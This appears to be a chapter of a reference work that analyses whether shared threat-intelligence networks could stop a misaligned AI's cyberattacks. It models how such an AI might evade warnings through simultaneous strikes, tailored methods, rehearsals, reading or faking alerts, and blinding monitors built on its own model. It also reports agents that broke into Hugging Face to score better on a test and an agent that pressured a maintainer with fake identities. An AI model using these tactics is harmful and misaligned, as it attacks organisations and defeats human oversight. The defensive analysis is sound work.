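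A detailed incident report could help attackers. That is a good reason to fix a flaw before describing it, as vendors do under coordinated disclosure, but not to keep the incident secret.

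## Would a pooled network learn from a misaligned AI's first strikes?

A law that makes a developer report a rogue agent protects the agent's next target only if somebody warns that target. A network of thousands of organisations could pass on such warnings automatically. If a misaligned AI began breaking into their systems, each attack would reveal something about the AI's methods, and the network might use information from the first few attacks to stop the rest.

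More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, endorsed part of this idea in an open letter on 27 August 2026, according to *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, argues that when organisations share tools, knowledge and tested fixes, one organisation's work can protect many others. It also asks security companies to share threat intelligence and measure how quickly they contain attacks. But it concerns "AI-enabled" attacks in general and doesn't mention misaligned AI.

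Researchers who write about misaligned AI mostly discuss how to detect it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists detection and early warning among the main challenges. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks incident sharing second in importance and notes that organisations now learn many lessons in isolation. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) seems to come closest to discussing a warning system. For that paper, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about using threat-intelligence methods to find AI systems outside human control. They conclude that this is partly feasible and propose an international monitoring body to warn policymakers, researchers and the public. They do not estimate how many later victims a warning would save.

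None of these works sets out the hopeful argument in full, so the premises and calculations below are this reference's own inference.

1. Somebody notices one of the first strikes.
2. The victim reports it.
3. The warning arrives before most of the later strikes.
4. The lesson of the first strike applies to the later ones.
5. The defenders who receive the warning act on it.
6. The AI cannot corrupt the network.

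In the first chapter's model, the first two premises make up the report rate, and the next three correspond to delay, transfer and uptake. The model has no term for the sixth, though a corrupted network could worsen all the others.

### Objections to the six premises

Few victims may notice anything. Of the twelve known targets in the 2026 incidents, only Hugging Face noticed and reported an attack itself. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), calls Hugging Face a unique target because it is an AI company that defends itself with AI. But a network needs only one alert victim to get started, and that victim need not have advanced tools. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent created fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. IST reports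 that the maintainer saw through the attempt and refused. An early report is least likely if the AI can guess which organisations are alert and attacks them last.

A victim that notices may still keep quiet, and a developer whose own model did the damage has even more reason to. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes one attempt to change this. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, has drafted rules for an exchange called SAFE. Members would have to report unauthorised break-ins by AI systems and some near misses, even if the AI believed its target was a simulation. They would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions and credentials as evidence. SAFE would offer no legal protection to members that come forward. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing, which is risky given how the break-ins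 by Google's model came to light.

SAFE's members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The AI would already have struck those organisations, and the next target would hear nothing until SAFE decided to tell it. In four days, an AI making 100 strikes an hour would reach 9,600 defenders.

The obvious way to respond faster is to automate. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026) calls existing exchanges "passive and retrospective" and proposes a system that would isolate parts of its members' networks in under two seconds. That would be fast enough for almost any attack. But members would let a program disconnect their machines only if they trusted its decisions, and many attacks, such as those that use stolen passwords, leave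 no proof that a program could check in two seconds.

The fourth premise may fail because an AI can change how it attacks. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents can vary their methods and adjust when they meet a defence, while many defences look for known attacks. Defenders could instead look for features that AI attacks share. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed suggested two: doing far more than a task requires, and using great skill for a trivial aim. Less than three weeks after this was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test, which fits the second description well. But a victim sees the skill before it can work out the aim, so this feature may be more useful for investigating an attack than for blocking it.

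Recipients also have to act. Brown writes that they must still judge the evidence and its relevance to their own systems, and that this judgment matters more as sharing gets faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, doubts that people respond well even to disasters. In a comment on Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he points out that Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. Events in 2026 were a little more encouraging, because OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face seems to have led Anthropic to search its own records.

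The last premise is hard to defend for any network that can change its members' systems, because an attacker who captures the network can reach them all. Members are safer if the network sends them evidence they can check for themselves. An AI could still interfere more subtly by reading the warnings or helping to write them.

### One target after another

The argument works best against an AI that attacks its targets one after another. In the first chapter's starting case, the warning spares about 3,020 of 10,000 defenders. It spares fewer as the attacker speeds up, and none once the attacker can finish before protection takes effect. The table shows the speed at which the warning no longer spares anyone, with a report rate of 2%.

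| Delay | Example | Strikes an hour at which the warning saves nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 84 days | OpenAI's notice to Australia | 5 |
| 24 hours | Starting case | 415 |
| 15 minutes | Roughly Microsoft's response to Bad Rabbit | 39,800 |
| 2 seconds | The proposed containment system | 18 million |

How fast a real AI would attack is uncertain. If the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had each targeted a different organisation, taking about 13 hours apiece, they would have averaged about 54 break-ins an hour, slow enough for a one-day warning to help. This may overstate their speed, because the agents shared credentials and ideas while working on a single target.

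A more capable AI could run in far greater numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the creator of the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. (Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic.) An attacker with that many copies could attack many targets at once.

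### All targets at once

If the AI strikes all 10,000 defenders at the same moment, they all fall victim however good the network is, because no strike comes early enough for its target to warn the others.

Small gaps between strikes make a large difference. If the attack takes an hour, a network with a 15-minute delay holds the total to about 7,020, almost the same as in the starting case. If the attack takes a minute, a 15-minute delay makes the warning too late to help. A two-second delay would hold the total to about 6,150, but no person could take part in a response that fast.

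The AI might reveal itself before the main attack, since an attack on 10,000 organisations would be hard to get right without practice. Suppose it rehearses on 100 real organisations, each with a 2% chance of noticing and reporting the rehearsal. The network then has an 87% chance of receiving at least one report. If the AI needs only 20 rehearsals, the chance falls to 33%, and if it can practise on its own copies of the software, the network will receive no reports.

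Fixing flaws before an attack is better than waiting for a warning. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model of the financial system. In the model, AI that helps with detection and response can reduce reversible losses. When losses are irreversible and spread through the whole system, defensive AI helps only if it prevents them. Defenders can still contribute to prevention by sharing information about flaws before an attacker uses them, as in coordinated disclosure.

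### A quiet campaign

An AI could also break in without doing any damage, keep its access and wait. Karnofsky describes AIs that mostly behave well while their numbers and influence grow. In this essay he argues only that people would be in trouble if AIs did this, not that AIs would want to. He compares the AIs to a population that doesn't revolt until it has a real chance of winning. Some would misbehave earlier, but he doubts that these incidents would make the world stop using AI. He thinks people would probably see some warning signs but might not be able to act in time to stop a takeover.

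IST's *Q&A* (2026) likewise predicts that people will lose control of an AI gradually, not overnight. A warning network would have difficulty with a gradual campaign because the first strikes don't look like strikes. By the time the AI does something that every victim notices, it is attacking all the defenders at once.

Waiting is risky for the AI too, because each organisation it has broken into is another place where somebody might find it. Suppose it has access to 1,000 organisations, and each has only a one in 10,000 chance of discovering it in any month. There is then about a 70% chance that at least one of them discovers it within a year. The others can then search their old logs for the same traces, as Okta's staff did when BeyondTrust gave them an IP address.

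That calculation assumes that the 1,000 organisations have independent chances of noticing the intruder. If they all use the same AI model to watch their systems, they may all miss it for the same reason. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that AI monitors built on one underlying model share a blind spot, which adding more copies does not remove. A second monitor that works differently could therefore help more than a thousand extra copies of the first.

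Sometimes no member could recognise an attack alone. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) deals with groups of AI agents that together gather information about a target while each agent looks harmless and follows the rules. To detect such a group, defenders would have to compare records of ordinary activity, which companies are likely to guard more closely than a list of malicious addresses.

Someone also has to connect incidents seen by different defenders. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines a scale of warning levels, and IST placed the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. Level 3 requires several incidents outside testing that show the same pattern in different deployments. If ten hospitals each saw one odd incident and told nobody, those incidents could meet the Level 3 criteria without anyone knowing.

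### A new method for each target

An attacker that tailors its method to each victim also defeats a shared warning, because what defenders learn from one strike doesn't apply to the next. Human attackers rarely do this because it takes too much skilled work. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI removes this limit by making attacks easy to tailor. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that attackers may be able to look for flaws during an operation instead of months ahead.

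The model can show how many methods an AI would need. Suppose it divides its 10,000 targets evenly among several unrelated methods and uses the methods in random order. The network has to learn each method separately, from that method's own victims. The table compares the starting case with a better network that has a 15-minute delay and 95% uptake. In both, protection against a known method works 80% of the time. (With many methods, each has few victims, so these figures allow for the luck of when the first report comes.)

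| Number of methods | Unprotected strikes, starting case | Unprotected strikes, better network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,980 | 2,460 |
| 10 | 7,160 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 8,530 | 5,710 |
| 1,000 | 9,810 | 9,350 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Using ten methods hardly helps the attacker, because each method still has 1,000 targets and the network learns to detect it early enough to save many of them. If the attacker uses 1,000 methods, even the better network is almost useless.

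The report rate also matters much more when the attacker uses many methods. Doubling it from 2% to 4% spares about ten defenders against one method, but about 610 against 100 methods in the starting case. A network that expects varied attacks should therefore put more effort into getting victims to notice and report them.

Finding 1,000 unrelated ways to break in would probably be hard even for a very capable AI, since many attacks that look different depend on the same weakness. Two ways to steal a session token may look nothing alike, for example, but both yield a useless token if tokens expire within minutes. OpenAI's experience is evidence against this, since its agents needed only two days to find a new way out through a product the company had just secured.

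### One warning to the developer

Every defence described so far has to reach thousands of organisations. But if the AI runs on its developer's servers, a victim may be able to protect them all by warning the developer, who can switch off every copy.

In the starting case, if the developer stops the AI 24 hours after the first report, the AI will have struck about 2,450 defenders, compared with 6,980 if the victim warns only the other members. Stopping the AI would prevent more strikes than warning members even if the developer took 69 hours. Switching off the AI also works when nobody acts on shared warnings or when the AI uses a new method for each target, because it doesn't depend on uptake or transfer.

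A developer that responds slowly is much less useful. OpenAI took four days to identify its own agents after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. In that time, an AI at the starting pace would have struck about 9,650 defenders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. The victim also has to know which developer to call. The open letter's request that AI companies make agents' identities traceable may be its most useful one for dealing with a misaligned AI.

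Even a developer that believes the warning may hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks are using. It could suspend the suspicious account first and stop the whole model only if the attacks continued, but each step adds delay. A victim should therefore warn the developer and the other defenders at the same time. Warning the other defenders takes little effort and still helps if the warning to the developer fails.

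An AI running on its own hardware can't be cut off this way. Zhuo and colleagues note that a developer can cut off access to a model it hosts but not to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledges in *The Defender's Window* that companies have since released open-weight models with hacking abilities.

An AI that runs on rented computers falls between these cases. Its developer may be unable to stop it, but the company that owns the computers can. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look for a runaway AI is among the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. They warn that outsiders can see much less when an AI runs entirely on local machines. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a sharing centre for developers, data-centre operators and the government. The operators' membership would matter a great deal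 here, because they could respond to a warning by stopping the AI, which a bank or hospital could not do.

Karnofsky accepts that the threat of being switched off would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way to secure servers that people could not shut down, for instance with the help of human allies. If that happened, switching off the copies at one company might not save many defenders. In the model, an attacker that loses half its copies still reaches every target, but more slowly. The extra time helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws or persuade more organisations to act.

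### An AI that reads the warnings

A network with thousands of members cannot keep its warnings secret for long. An AI might read them by breaking into one member's systems, or through access a member gave it for security work. Once the AI knows what defenders are looking for, it can change its method. If that lowered transfer from 0.8 to 0.2 in the starting case, unprotected strikes would rise from about 6,980 to 9,250.

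A secret warning could protect more defenders than a public one, even with far fewer recipients. If secrecy keeps transfer at 0.8, a secret warning that 12.5% of defenders act on saves as many as a public warning that 50% act on. It would therefore make sense to tell cloud providers and large software companies first, since each can protect many others. Secrecy matters less when the warning comes with a complete fix, because the AI cannot exploit a closed flaw even if it has read about it.

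The AI could also send warnings of its own, and a flood of false ones could teach people to ignore the network.

False warnings can appear without an attacker. *Blockchain and AI* (2026) notes that language models that process threat intelligence sometimes invent indicators or attribute attacks to the wrong source, and these errors then spread through the network. Someone can also manipulate these models by hiding instructions in the material they read. A misaligned AI would know that defenders' models would read any files and messages it left behind.

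In the most awkward case, the AI behind the attacks is the same model that defenders use to detect them. It might overlook its own copies' activity or describe a serious break-in as routine. Karnofsky repeatedly warns that the AIs people turn to for help may be coordinating with the hostile ones.

Defenders can reduce this risk by using models from different developers and by keeping some simple checks that do not use AI. Hugging Face did the first by accident when it fell back on an open model to analyse its attack logs, and so did not depend on the company whose agents had attacked it. Using several models helps only if they do not all share the same fault.

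### Buterin and the authors of AI 2027

That condition is central to a dispute about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, companies race to build more capable AI without learning to make it trustworthy, and a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the AI wins too easily because the scenario gives it enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He expects defenders to have the advantage in computer security eventually, because developers will be able to use AI to find the flaws in their code before they release it.

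Buterin doesn't discuss threat-intelligence networks, but he imagines something similar for disease: an automatic system that would go from the discovery of a new pathogen to instructions for adjusting people's immune systems against it. He thinks that collective defences of this kind could work on three conditions:

- local authorities that the AI does not control run the world's physical security
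- the AI cannot hack and disable all the other defences at once
- the AI does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves

A warning network would need much the same conditions. The first resembles the premise that the AI cannot corrupt the network, the second rules out the simultaneous attack, and the third sustains uptake.

Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could take over a central defence and use it to attack. By that standard, a network whose members share information about flaws and fix their own systems is safer than a central body with the power to act on everyone's computers. He calls his arguments speculative.

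Kokotajlo accepts that a single dominant AI would be dangerous and that defenders would have more room if progress were slower. He also grants that careful preparation by a rival company with a trustworthy AI could stop any particular method of attack. But he doubts that such a rival would exist, because nobody in the scenario has learned to make AIs loyal, and he imagines that the leading companies have absorbed or crushed their competitors. He argues that even a trustworthy AI would probably lose if it were six months behind, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy that the defenders had missed. He would be more hopeful if several US companies were within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI.

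He also disagrees about the sheep. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they cannot give everyone body armour, and he thinks the choice between catching attackers and protecting potential victims should depend on the case. For the most powerful AIs, he sees no substitute for making sure they are trustworthy.

Tom Davidson, who took part in the discussion, thinks a six-month lead matters less, because it would take years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. He and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether a misaligned AI could quietly neglect the defences that might stop it. Davidson suggests asking human experts to list the best defensive projects and checking whether the AI has left any out. Kokotajlo replies that people would argue about whether an omission was suspicious and would never agree firmly enough to act. A warning network would have the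 same problem, because it is hard to tell an AI that hides an attack from one that failed to notice it.

Even if all the leading AIs were misaligned, they might not be on the same side. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, told Kokotajlo that the AIs would probably work together against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that any one of them could inform on the others in exchange for a deal with people. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which AI was being honest once the AIs were much smarter than people. But if people could check an informant's story, it might reveal a covert campaign before any of the victims noticed a strike.
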